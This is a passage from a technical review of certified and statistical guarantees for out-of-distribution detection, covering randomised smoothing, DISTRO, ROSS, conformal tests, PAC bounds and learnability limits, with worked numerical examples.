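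Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued in 2022 that certified methods could not compete with adversarially trained ones at the common radius of 8/255. At that radius, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 39.2%, while their own method, ATD, averaged 86.2% over eight outlier datasets when the attack changed only the outliers. These figures favor ATD, but the eight datasets include much easier ones than CIFAR-100, and a better attack could still lower ATD's figure. ACET and ATOM, which Meinke and colleagues retrained for a smaller radius, had AUROCs below 2% under attack on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

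In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) criticise ProoD for its low guarantees and its need for an external dataset. Their method, DISTRO, uses a denoiser to remove some of an attacker's changes before classification. They report an average improvement over earlier methods of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100 across all their detection measures. For l∞ balls, however, DISTRO still relies on a discriminator of ProoD's type, which also limits DISTRO's guaranteed AUROC.

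The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) found that researchers had done only limited work on provable guarantees. It also noted that papers on robust detection use different attacks and share no standard test, which makes even the empirical results hard to compare.

More recent related papers have mostly pursued other goals. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, from May 2026, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the median of the detection scores. If that median is high enough, the method also rewards scores that vary little. The paper reports AUROCs under attack up to 40 points higher than those of earlier methods, but its evidence for robustness is that the attacks it tested failed.

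*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) proves that, for networks whose output is guaranteed not to change faster than their input, its detector rejects every successful adversarial example within a stated l2 distance. This protects against altered images of the familiar classes, but an outlier that the network classifies by a wide margin would still pass.

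As of October 2026, no published method seems to have improved on ProoD's combination of high accuracy and guaranteed AUROC over l∞ balls around outliers.

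## Certificates from random smoothing and from verification after training

GOOD and ProoD get useful certificates because their training includes interval bounds. Randomised smoothing works with any model. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and bounds a statistic of the outputs over all inputs within a given Euclidean distance (an l2 ball). Verification after training also starts from a finished network, but aims to prove tighter bounds for the network itself.

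### Bounding the mean of a score

The standard method, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), certifies a label. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common class. If that class has a share p of the results, and p is above 50%, it is also the most common class for every input within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p). Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share of 84.1% gives a distance of σ.

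A stable label can come with any level of confidence. If 95% of the noisy copies of a chimpanzee photograph get the label "dog", the certificate proves that nearby photographs get it too, whether each vote has 15% or 99% confidence behind it. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, found very little correlation between certified radius and confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They therefore average the probabilities instead of counting votes:

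$$g_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_k(x+\delta)\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

For every x′ within a distance R of x, their first theorem gives

$$g_k(x') \le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(g_k(x)) + R/\sigma\big).$$

Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the model gives class k a probability of 100% on one side of a flat boundary and 0% on the other, and the cloud moves perpendicular to the boundary. If each of ten classes has a mean probability of 10% over the noisy copies, the bound at R = σ is 39%, even though the smoothed confidence at x is already as low as possible.

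The bound is this high because a mean of 10% could come from one copy in ten with 100% and the rest with 0%. A second theorem also uses the distribution of the probabilities. With a single cut-off s, it becomes

$$g_k(x') \le s + (1-s)\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(P[p_k(x+\delta)\ge s]) + R/\sigma\big).$$

If the network gives class k a probability of 15% or more on only 1% of the noisy copies, the bound at R = σ falls to 23%.

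Kumar and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on confidence but tested only the lower ones, which guarantee that confidence in a predicted class stays high. Their experiments therefore don't show how low a certified upper bound would be on real outliers. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a certified confidence may not match the chance that the prediction is correct.

### A median-smoothing example

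The bound on the mean requires a score with known limits, such as 0 and 1. The energy score has none. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, avoid this problem by using the median. If M(x) is the median score of the noisy copies of x, and Q_q(x) is the score that a share q of them do not exceed, then for every x′ within a distance R

$$M(x') \le Q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(x).$$

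Suppose σ is 0.25 and a detector accepts inputs with a median confidence of at least 70%. Suppose also that 50% of the noisy copies of one outlier have a confidence below 20%, 84.1% are below 50%, and 90% are below 70%. Φ(R/σ) is 84.1% for R = 0.25, so the median confidence is at most 50% for every input within 0.25 of the outlier, and the detector rejects all of them. The largest radius at which rejection is certain is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(90%), or 0.32. This is the same formula as for labels, because the detector in effect takes a majority vote over the noisy copies to accept or reject. The remaining 10% of copies could have 100% confidence without changing the result.

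An operator has to estimate these percentages from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies score below 70%, the true share is at least 86.7% with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the certified radius from 0.32 to 0.28. The certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Larger radii need many samples. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 at the same confidence level.

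The certificate covers only the median confidence over noisy copies of an image. *Position* (2025) explains that randomised smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier rather than the original. The original could still have 99% confidence on the unaltered outlier, so an operator who runs it once without noise has no guarantee. For the guarantee to hold, the detector must compute the median for every incoming image, including familiar ones.

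Chiang and colleagues tested object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture, rather than out-of-distribution detectors. They used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, so each evaluation takes 2,000 times as much computation. Without any attack, smoothing lowered one detector's average precision from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the guaranteed average precision was 4.2%. An attack reduced the smoothed detector's recall by only 1.1%, so they think the guarantee is probably quite loose.

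The l2 ball also differs from the l∞ balls used for GOOD and ProoD. For CIFAR images, the corners of an l∞ ball of radius 0.01 lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.55 from its center, so a certified l2 radius of 0.28 covers an l∞ ball of radius only 0.005. But it also covers a change of 0.28 to a single pixel value, which the l∞ ball of radius 0.01 excludes.

### Certifying evidence instead of confidence

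Smoothing can also certify decisions based on scores other than confidence. A Dirichlet-based model outputs a positive number α_k for each class k, and the probability of that class is α_k divided by α₀, the sum of the outputs. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both give each class a probability of 50%, but the second represents 100 times as much evidence. A detector can use α₀ as its score, so that an ambiguous but familiar image gets a high score and an unfamiliar one a low score. This addresses part of Li and colleagues' objection that low confidence and unfamiliarity are different properties.

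*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) applies randomised smoothing to the decision whether an input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution. The resulting certificate doesn't limit confidence. For example, the output (0.99, 0.01) represents very little evidence but has a confidence of 99%.

Without smoothing, attacks left these uncertainty scores much less able to separate correct from wrong predictions. Kopetzki and colleagues measured this ability on CIFAR-10 by the area under the precision-recall curve. An attack within an l2 distance of 0.5 reduced the area from 98.7% to 7.8% for the model PostNet, and from 92.9% to 37.6% for PriorNet, the only one of the four models trained with outliers. The attack targeted the predicted class, not the uncertainty. Some of the decline occurs because the measure's chance level falls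 when the attack leaves fewer correct predictions.

Meinke and colleagues note that the smoothed Dirichlet-based models have clearly lower AUROCs than the best detectors even without an attack.

### DISTRO: three parts with different guarantees

DISTRO, by Franco and colleagues, puts a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. DISTRO adds noise to the input, removes it in one step and classifies the result, while the discriminator processes the original image. DISTRO also applies randomised smoothing to the combined model.

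| Part | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Discriminator | Upper bound on confidence over an l∞ ball, and uniform confidence far from the data under ProoD's conditions |
| Randomised smoothing | Bound over an l2 ball, for the smoothed model only and with a small chance of error |
| Denoiser | None by itself |

The discriminator's certificate assumes the worst possible classifier, so the denoiser cannot invalidate or improve it. The table gives AUROCs in percent at an l∞ radius of 0.01, averaged over several outlier datasets.

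| In-distribution | Method | Clean | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 98.7 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 98.7 | 83.2 | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 90.9 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 90.9 | 62.8 | 37.5 |

Only the adversarial AUROC improved. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so part of the gain may come from weaker attacks. In a second comparison, with retrained networks, the adversarial AUROC rose by only 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, while the guaranteed AUROC fell by 4 and 8 points.

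The same comparison lists ATOM with a guaranteed AUROC of 97.6% and an adversarial AUROC of 62.8% for the same l∞ radius. At least one of these figures is wrong, because the guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound on the worst case and cannot exceed the adversarial AUROC, which is an upper bound.

The denoiser had a larger measured effect on in-distribution images. Under attacks with radius 2/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 2.7% for ProoD and 73.3% for DISTRO, and DISTRO lost no accuracy on unaltered images.

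#### Why the l2 theorem cannot certify low confidence

Let p be the smoothed confidence at x. If p is above 50%, the theorem by Franco and colleagues states that within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) the smoothed confidence is at most

$$p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For p = 60%, this gives 80%. Above about 66%, the formula exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. The bound is never below 50%, and it doesn't apply to an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 20%, the kind of result a good detector should produce. Kumar and colleagues' first theorem does apply to that outlier, and limits its confidence to 37% within a distance of σ/2.

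The paper also reports a "guaranteed" AUROC for l2 balls, but this is not a lower bound on the worst case. Franco and colleagues calculate the upper bound for both in-distribution images and outliers, and give a score of zero to every image with a smoothed confidence of 50% or less. If an in-distribution image has a smoothed confidence of 75% and an outlier has 60%, their formula gives 129% and 80%, so the pair counts as correctly ranked. But the outlier's certified bound of 80% is higher than the in-distribution image's smoothed confidence of 75%. An outlier with a smoothed confidence of 45% gets the lowest possible score, although the theorem provides no bound for it.

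Because the formula increases with p, computing this AUROC essentially means ranking unaltered images by their smoothed confidence. DISTRO scored 89.0% on CIFAR-10 and ProoD 52.4%. The gap suggests that denoising helps a classifier cope with random noise, but it is not evidence of protection against an attacker. This measure and two related l2 measures account for more than half of DISTRO's 13-point lead over ProoD in the paper's overall CIFAR-10 average.

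### ROSS: median smoothing without a certificate

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* proposes a method called ROSS, which applies median smoothing to existing detection scores. The paper motivates the method with theory but proves no bound on the score. ROSS creates 25 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 and calculates the median score M and the median absolute deviation V, which is the typical distance of the scores from M. The final score is

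$$S = \min(M,c) + \max(0,\,M-c)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{V}\Big),$$

where c is the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The bonus λ/V rewards stable scores, because the researchers expect noise to change the scores of outliers more.

The theorem from Chiang and colleagues could in principle certify M, but 25 copies are far too few. Even if all 25 score below the threshold, the share of all noisy copies that do so could be as low as 75.9% at 99.9% confidence, which certifies an l2 radius of 0.07. The smallest attack in the paper, with an l∞ radius of 2/255, can move an image by 0.43 in l2 distance. Certifying rejection over that ball with the same noise would require about 99.999% of noisy copies to score below the threshold, and roughly a million samples to confirm it.

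The evidence for robustness therefore comes from attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet tests used only unaltered images, and the average AUROC was 84.2%. The table below gives CIFAR-10 AUROCs in percent, averaged over six outlier collections. The base score is GEN, which measures how spread out the class probabilities are.

| Noise σ | No attack | Outliers attacked, 2/255 | Outliers attacked, 8/255 |
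|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 50.5 |

GEN without smoothing scored 56.9% at radius 2/255 and 3.5% at 8/255, so ROSS helped considerably. However, the best setting under the strongest attack was only slightly better than guessing, and it scored more than six points lower on unaltered images than the lowest noise level did. On CIFAR-100, the best version scored 44.7% when the strongest attack changed the outliers. The results were similar when the attacks changed in-distribution images instead. According to the paper, adversarially trained defences such as ALOE and ATOM may still be better against stronger attacks.

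Most of the benefit seems to come from the median. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the stability bonus raised the average AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% with GEN but lowered it from 87.5% to 84.4% with the energy score. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it made almost no difference. The bonus applies only to inputs whose median already exceeds the threshold c, so ROSS and plain median smoothing accept the same inputs at that threshold. The paper reports lower FPR95 values for ROSS on CIFAR-10, but it follows the OpenOOD procedure, so these are probably false alarm rates at a different threshold.

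The main attacks took 40 gradient steps against the base score, not against ROSS. An adaptive attack targeted ROSS and averaged gradients over random noise, but it left the AUROC about three points higher than the attack on the base score did. An attack that targets ROSS directly should normally do at least as well, so a stronger one may exist. ROSS took 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for plain confidence. The difference was small because the graphics card processed the 25 copies in parallel.

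### Verifying a network after training

Interval bounds are usually uninformative for networks that were not trained for them, but a calculation that uses more compute can give tighter bounds. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) presents such a calculation, which also works for networks with random components. For example, a dropout network switches off random units and averages the resulting probabilities, and the certificate bounds that average.

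The method lets the values in each layer vary within their intervals but adds a penalty function that links each layer to the one before. Every choice of penalty gives a valid upper bound, and an optimiser searches for the penalty that gives the lowest one.

In the small two-pixel network from the section on ball certificates, interval bounds allow a lead of 2, because they let both hidden units reach 0.2 at once. The penalty can use the fact that h₁ + h₂ always equals |x₁ − x₂|, which is at most 0.2. With a penalty of θ(h₁ + h₂) and θ between 0 and 5, the bound on the lead 5(h₁ + h₂) is

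$$\max_{h}\,(5-\theta)(h_1+h_2) + \max_{x}\,\theta\,|x_1-x_2| = 0.4(5-\theta) + 0.2\,\theta = 2 - 0.2\,\theta.$$

With θ = 0, this is the interval bound of 2. With θ = 5, it is the true maximum of 1.

Berrada and colleagues prove that an ideal penalty always gives the exact answer when the property concerns an average output. For a large network, however, calculating the bound with that penalty is as hard as solving the original problem, so they use simpler penalties that give a looser bound. They also assume that every layer's output has fixed limits. Layer outputs in a Bayesian network with normally distributed weights have no such limits, so the network's certificate can hold only with high probability.

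The method raised the guaranteed AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0% to 29% for a dropout network trained on CIFAR-10 without regard to verification. A second test required low average confidence for every noise distribution in a given class, not just for every fixed change to the image. On that test, the guaranteed AUROC rose from 5% to 23%.

According to Meinke and colleagues, these guarantees are significantly weaker than GOOD's. GOOD's training adjusts the weights until a simple bound becomes tight, whereas a verifier works with weights that are already fixed. The network's true worst-case AUROC may still be well above 29%. Networks such as ACET also sometimes resist strong attacks although interval bounds certify nothing about them, and better verification could show how much of that resistance is real.

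### Domain certificates for language models

In *Shh, Don't Say That!*, Emde and colleagues (2025) instead certify that a language model built for one subject, such as tax advice, is very unlikely to produce text on other subjects, whatever prompt it receives.

Their method adds a second language model, trained only on text about the intended subject. Let G(y) be the probability that this model gives to a response y, regardless of the prompt. The system draws a response from the main model and returns it only if the main model's probability for it is at most c·G(y), where c depends on the length of the response. After T rejected draws, it declines to answer. Each draw can produce and return y with a probability of at most c·G(y), so for every prompt x

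$$P(y \mid x) \le T\,c\,G(y).$$

If a piece of medical advice y has G(y) = 10⁻³⁰, with c = 10¹⁰ and T = 5, no prompt can make the model produce that exact text with a probability above 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

This guarantee covers all prompts, whereas a confidence certificate covers a ball around one input. But the guarantee limits what the system writes, not its confidence. The system may respond to a medical question with a sentence about tax and give that sentence a probability close to 100%. It doesn't have to detect that the question is unfamiliar.

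The bound also applies to each response separately. If 10²⁵ off-topic responses each have a bound of 5 × 10⁻²⁰, the bounds add up to far more than 1, so they don't limit the total probability of an off-topic response. The bound is low only for responses to which the second model gives a low probability, and developers have to check whether it does this on examples of off-topic text.

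## Guarantees on error rates over a distribution

An error-rate guarantee limits how often a decision rule is wrong on inputs drawn at random from a distribution, whereas a confidence certificate covers every input in a ball, including any that an attacker picks. Error-rate guarantees work with any network and any detection score. In-distribution data are enough to limit false alarms, but limiting missed outliers requires information about the outliers.

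### Conformal p-values

The test by Bates and colleagues, which the first section applied to 20 images, ranks a new input among n calibration inputs. These come from the in-distribution and play no part in training the detector. If s is the detection score, the p-value of a new input x is

$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

With 99 calibration images, every p-value is a whole percentage. If three calibration images score no higher than the new image, its p-value is 4%, and a rule that rejects at 5% or below rejects it. If five do, the p-value is 6% and the rule accepts it. The rule therefore rejects a new image exactly when its score is among the five lowest of the 100 scores, including its own.

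The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the 100 inputs does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the new image is in-distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is exactly 5% without ties and at most 5% with them. This holds even if the score is poor at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

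Calibrating on the network's own training data can break exchangeability, because the network may score new images differently. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that detectors with a nominal false alarm limit of 10% had an average false alarm rate of 19.4% when calibrated on training data and 10.0% when calibrated on held-out test data.

The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets. For any one set, the actual false alarm rate follows a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration images and a 5% limit, the rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and about one set in 40 gives a rate above 10%. With 999 images, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 percentage points.

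Bates and colleagues therefore also provide adjusted p-values that are valid at all thresholds at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment raises a p-value of 2.5% to about 3.8%, so the detector flags fewer outliers at the same threshold.

### Testing many inputs

Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a system processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are outliers. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it flags about 495 ordinary images. Even if it catches every outlier, 83% of its alarms are false.

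The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share, called the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs is then at most α. The guarantee needed a proof because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. The same dependence invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the error rate of Fisher's test approaches 20.5% instead of the intended 5% as both sets grow.

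The calibration set also has to be large enough for the procedure to detect outliers. With 99 calibration images, no p-value can be below 1%. For α = 10% and 10,000 images, the procedure can flag images with a p-value of 1% only if there are at least 1,000 of them. About 100 ordinary images and at most 100 outliers would typically have such a p-value, so the procedure would flag nothing, making no false discoveries but missing every outlier. With 9,999 calibration images, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01%, and the procedure can flag images with that p-value if there are at least ten of them.

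None of these results limits the false acceptance rate. If the score is a random number unrelated to the image, a 5% rule accepts 95% of the outliers. With a different score, the rule can accept all of them, as in the earlier example where the classifier had almost 100% confidence on outliers at x = 10. ProoD came close to accepting all outliers under attack.

### Limiting missed outliers with unlabelled data

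*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) limits the false acceptance rate by using a second, unlabelled collection of both in-distribution inputs and outliers. One example is classifying insects in freshwater samples. A new sample contains some species the classifier was not trained to recognise, and scientists may be able to estimate their share of the sample.

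Let π be the share of outliers in the mixed collection. Let A_in(t), A_out(t) and A_mix(t) be the shares of in-distribution inputs, outliers and mixed inputs that score at or above the threshold t. The mixed share is a weighted average of the other two, which gives

$$A_{\text{out}}(t) = \frac{A_{\text{mix}}(t) - (1-\pi)\,A_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}.$$

This is the false acceptance rate, calculated without any labelled outliers. For example, suppose 10% of the mixed insects are unknown species, and a threshold accepts 80% of the clean collection and 73% of the mixed one. Accepted insects of known species make up 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the mixed collection, so the false acceptance rate is (0.73 − 0.72)/0.1, or 10%. The algorithm estimates this rate for each possible threshold and picks the lowest threshold whose estimated rate is at most a target q.

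Small measurement errors have a large effect because the formula divides by π. If the mixed collection's acceptance rate were 74% instead of 73%, the estimated false acceptance rate would double to 20%. Liu and colleagues prove that the true rate is at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ if each collection contains more than

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\Big(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\Big)\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\Big)^2$$

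inputs. The proof uses a known limit on how far a measured distribution can stray from the true one, and the last factor shows how much the formula magnifies those errors. For ε = δ = 5%, each collection needs about 7,900 inputs if half of the mixed ones are outliers, 315,000 if 10% are, and 35 million if 1% are.

These requirements are stricter than necessary. In tests on artificial data with 10% outliers, Liu and colleagues used 10,000 inputs per collection and achieved detection rates that the theorem guarantees only with about 862,000.

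The guarantee holds regardless of the detector's quality, but a worse detector raises more false alarms. If the detector's scores are random, catching 95% of outliers means also flagging 95% of ordinary inputs. With a target detection rate of 95%, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets, most of which do not contain images. It was higher on the two image datasets.

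An upper limit on the share of outliers is enough if, at every threshold, the detector accepts outliers no more often than ordinary inputs. In the insect example, assuming that 20% of inputs are outliers when the true share is 10% raises the estimated false acceptance rate from 10% to 45%, so the algorithm chooses a stricter threshold than necessary. In the experiments, overestimating the share by at most one percentage point raised the false alarm rate by between 1 and 33.6 percentage points.

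The condition on the detector fails whenever its AUROC is below 50%, as it is for ProoD's CIFAR-100 discriminator on smooth noise. Suppose the insect detector accepts every unknown species but only 80% of the known ones, so that it accepts 82% of the mixed collection. Assuming that 20% of the collection are outliers gives an estimated false acceptance rate of 90%, but the true rate is 100%.

This kind of guarantee still holds if the share of outliers changes later, but not if their distribution changes. Liu and colleagues therefore consider it unsuitable for adversarial settings, where someone can choose new outliers after seeing the detector.

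### Why no detector works against every out-distribution

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better than random performance without assumptions about which out-distributions matter. For example, suppose the outliers follow the distribution of those in-distribution inputs that a given detector scores as more familiar than the median. If there are no ties, the detector's AUROC is 25%. One may reasonably decide that no detector should have to catch these outliers, because they look exactly like familiar inputs, but that decision is already an assumption about the out-distribution.

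Fang, Li and colleagues ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) when a detector can learn its task from in-distribution data alone, and they extend the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They call a task learnable if one algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available rule as the training data grow, at a common rate for every combination of in-distribution, out-distribution and outlier share under consideration.

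Let R_in(h) and R_out(h) be the average losses of a rule h on in-distribution inputs and on outliers, and let π again be the share of outliers. A necessary condition for learning is

$$\inf_h\big[(1-\pi)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R_{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where inf is the lowest value that the available rules can reach or approach. The condition means that a single rule can be practically the best for both kinds of input at once. It is necessary because the training data contain no outliers and therefore do not reveal their share. The algorithm has to choose the same rule whether outliers are rare or common.

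#### When the distributions overlap

Suppose half of the in-distribution inputs and half of the outliers are the same image z, and all the other inputs are easy to tell apart. A detector that accepts z misses half of the outliers, and one that rejects z raises a false alarm on half of the in-distribution inputs.

| Share of outliers | Error if the rule accepts z | Error if the rule rejects z |
|---|---|---|
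| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The training data are the same in both rows. Whatever the algorithm does with z, even if it decides at random, its expected error in one of the rows is at least 20 percentage points above the best possible, and more training data would not help.

The first impossibility theorem generalises this. When all distributions are possible, detection is not learnable if any two of the available rules disagree about whether to accept some input.

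#### When they do not overlap

The condition can fail even when the in-distribution and the outliers do not overlap. Suppose inputs are numbers and each rule accepts the numbers in one interval. If the in-distribution consists of the values 1 and 3 and all outliers equal 2, some interval accepts both 1 and 3 and another rejects 2, but no interval does both.

The second impossibility theorem covers non-overlapping distributions under three assumptions: each input has at least one rule that rejects it, the number of inputs a rule can accept has no finite limit, and the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval accepts the outer two of three points and rejects the middle one. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary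 classification learnable, and typical neural networks of a fixed size have one. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC.

#### Where learning remains possible

If there are only finitely many possible inputs and the in-distribution and out-of-distribution do not overlap, a detector can memorise the training inputs and reject everything else. With enough data, it will have seen almost everything the in-distribution produces. For one in-distribution class, Fang and colleagues prove that detection in this case is learnable exactly when the available rules include practically every way of accepting some inputs and rejecting the rest. The theorem assumes that one of the rules accepts every input and that each input is rejected by at least one rule.

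Digital images meet the finiteness requirement, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 8-bit images of CIFAR size. If a random half of them were in-distribution and the other half were outliers, a detector would have to be trained on a large share of the in-distribution half to do much better than guessing.

Restricting the outliers is more realistic. Fang and colleagues consider a finite number of in-distributions, each with its own set of possible out-distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each in-distribution, one rule is nearly the best for both the in-distribution and every out-distribution in its set. With n training examples, the error above the best possible falls almost as fast as 1/√n. They argue that detection is therefore learnable for far outliers, whose content and style clearly differ from those of the training images, but that no single algorithm should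 be expected to work in every setting.

Another option is to relax the definition of learnability. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learning, where one sample size must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learning, where the sample size may depend on the case. They show that several negative results become positive for non-uniform learning. This change would not help with the picture z, because no amount of in-distribution data reveals the share of outliers.

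### Why a ball certificate escapes these results

The impossibility results concern detectors that must handle outliers without any information about them. A ball certificate bounds a fixed network's confidence at every point in a ball around a given centre, and the proof does not require the network to have learned what outliers look like.

An operator cannot rely on certified balls to predict how the network will treat the next outlier, because that outlier may lie outside all of them.

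### When the data change after calibration

A conformal test loses its guarantee if the distribution of ordinary inputs changes after calibration. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, cites work from 2019 and 2023 that extends conformal methods to covariate shift. The usual correction weights each calibration input by how much more common such inputs have become. If the ratio of older to younger patients at a hospital doubles, each older patient's score counts twice as much relative to a younger patient's. The operator has to know or estimate these weights.

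The calibration set can also contain outliers. If the ten lowest of 99 calibration scores belong to outliers, a 5% rule rejects only inputs that score below the fifth-lowest score. The rule will cause few false alarms but will typically miss about half of the outliers of the same kind. According to *Self-Poisoning*, Bashari and colleagues (2025) showed that conformal tests with contaminated reference data remain conservative, and used some labelled outliers to recover detection power. Wang (2026) analysed when removing suspicious calibration inputs preserves the guarantee.

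*Self-Poisoning*, a preprint by one independent researcher, addresses both problems with one method, CDC, which sets the threshold from the unlabelled inputs that the detector receives. Suppose at most 5% of these are outliers and the false alarm limit is 10%. The detector can then flag 9.5% of all inputs, because even if every flagged input were ordinary, that would be at most 10% of the ordinary ones. CDC also leaves a margin for sampling error.

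In 1,695 test runs with drift, CDC's false alarm rate averaged 4.2%. It typically detected about two thirds as many outliers as a threshold set with labelled data. In these tests, CDC used its own estimate of the upper limit on the share of outliers. That estimate is reliable only under a condition that unlabelled data cannot confirm. The condition is not needed if an operator supplies a correct limit.

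#### A limit on detection without labels

The same paper proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable. It compares two situations with a false alarm limit of 10%. In the first, ordinary inputs have not changed, but 5% of all inputs are outliers that score exactly like the most unusual 10% of ordinary inputs. Inputs with these scores therefore make up 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5% of all inputs. In the second, there are no outliers, but ordinary inputs have changed so that 14.5% of them have these scores.

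The unlabelled scores look identical in both situations, so the detector has to use the same threshold. The limit in the second situation allows it to flag at most 10 of the 14.5 percentage points, so in the first situation it catches at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the outliers. If 10% of the inputs are outliers, the maximum falls to 53%.

### A valid guarantee on a detector that stops detecting

*Self-Poisoning* mainly studies detectors that keep learning from unlabelled inputs. One type adds the inputs that look most like outliers to a dictionary and compares later inputs with it. If it adds a fixed share of each batch, a batch without outliers adds only ordinary inputs. Similar ordinary inputs then look suspicious, so the detector wrongly adds more of them. When outliers made up at most 10% of inputs and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the dictionary consisted of ordinary inputs. The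 AUROC fell by 16.3 percentage points on average, and by 11.4 in a repetition with new random seeds.

WARDEN, the detector from the stress test in the first section, prevents this by comparing each candidate with a fixed reserve of in-distribution inputs. Its limit on false alarms holds no matter what outliers an attacker inserts, because these outliers do not affect how an in-distribution input ranks within the reserve.

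In the stress test, moving the outliers close to inputs in this reserve cut WARDEN's detection rate to 0.4%, while its average false alarm rate was 4.5%. WARDEN splits its 10% false alarm allowance equally between a test based on in-distribution data and one based on the dictionary. The moved outliers no longer entered the dictionary, so only the first test still raised alarms, and the false alarm rate was near that test's 5% limit.

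Rejecting 4.5% of inputs at random would have caught 4.5% of the outliers, about eleven times as many as WARDEN did. WARDEN probably caught so few because its score measures distance to stored in-distribution examples. An outlier that has moved three quarters of the way to such an example can score as more familiar than most ordinary inputs.

The paper attributes the loss to its theorem about detection without labels. But at the outlier shares tested, 5% and 10%, that theorem still allows detection rates of up to 69% and 53%, respectively, so it does not explain a fall to 0.4%. A different score might detect more of these outliers under the same false alarm limit.
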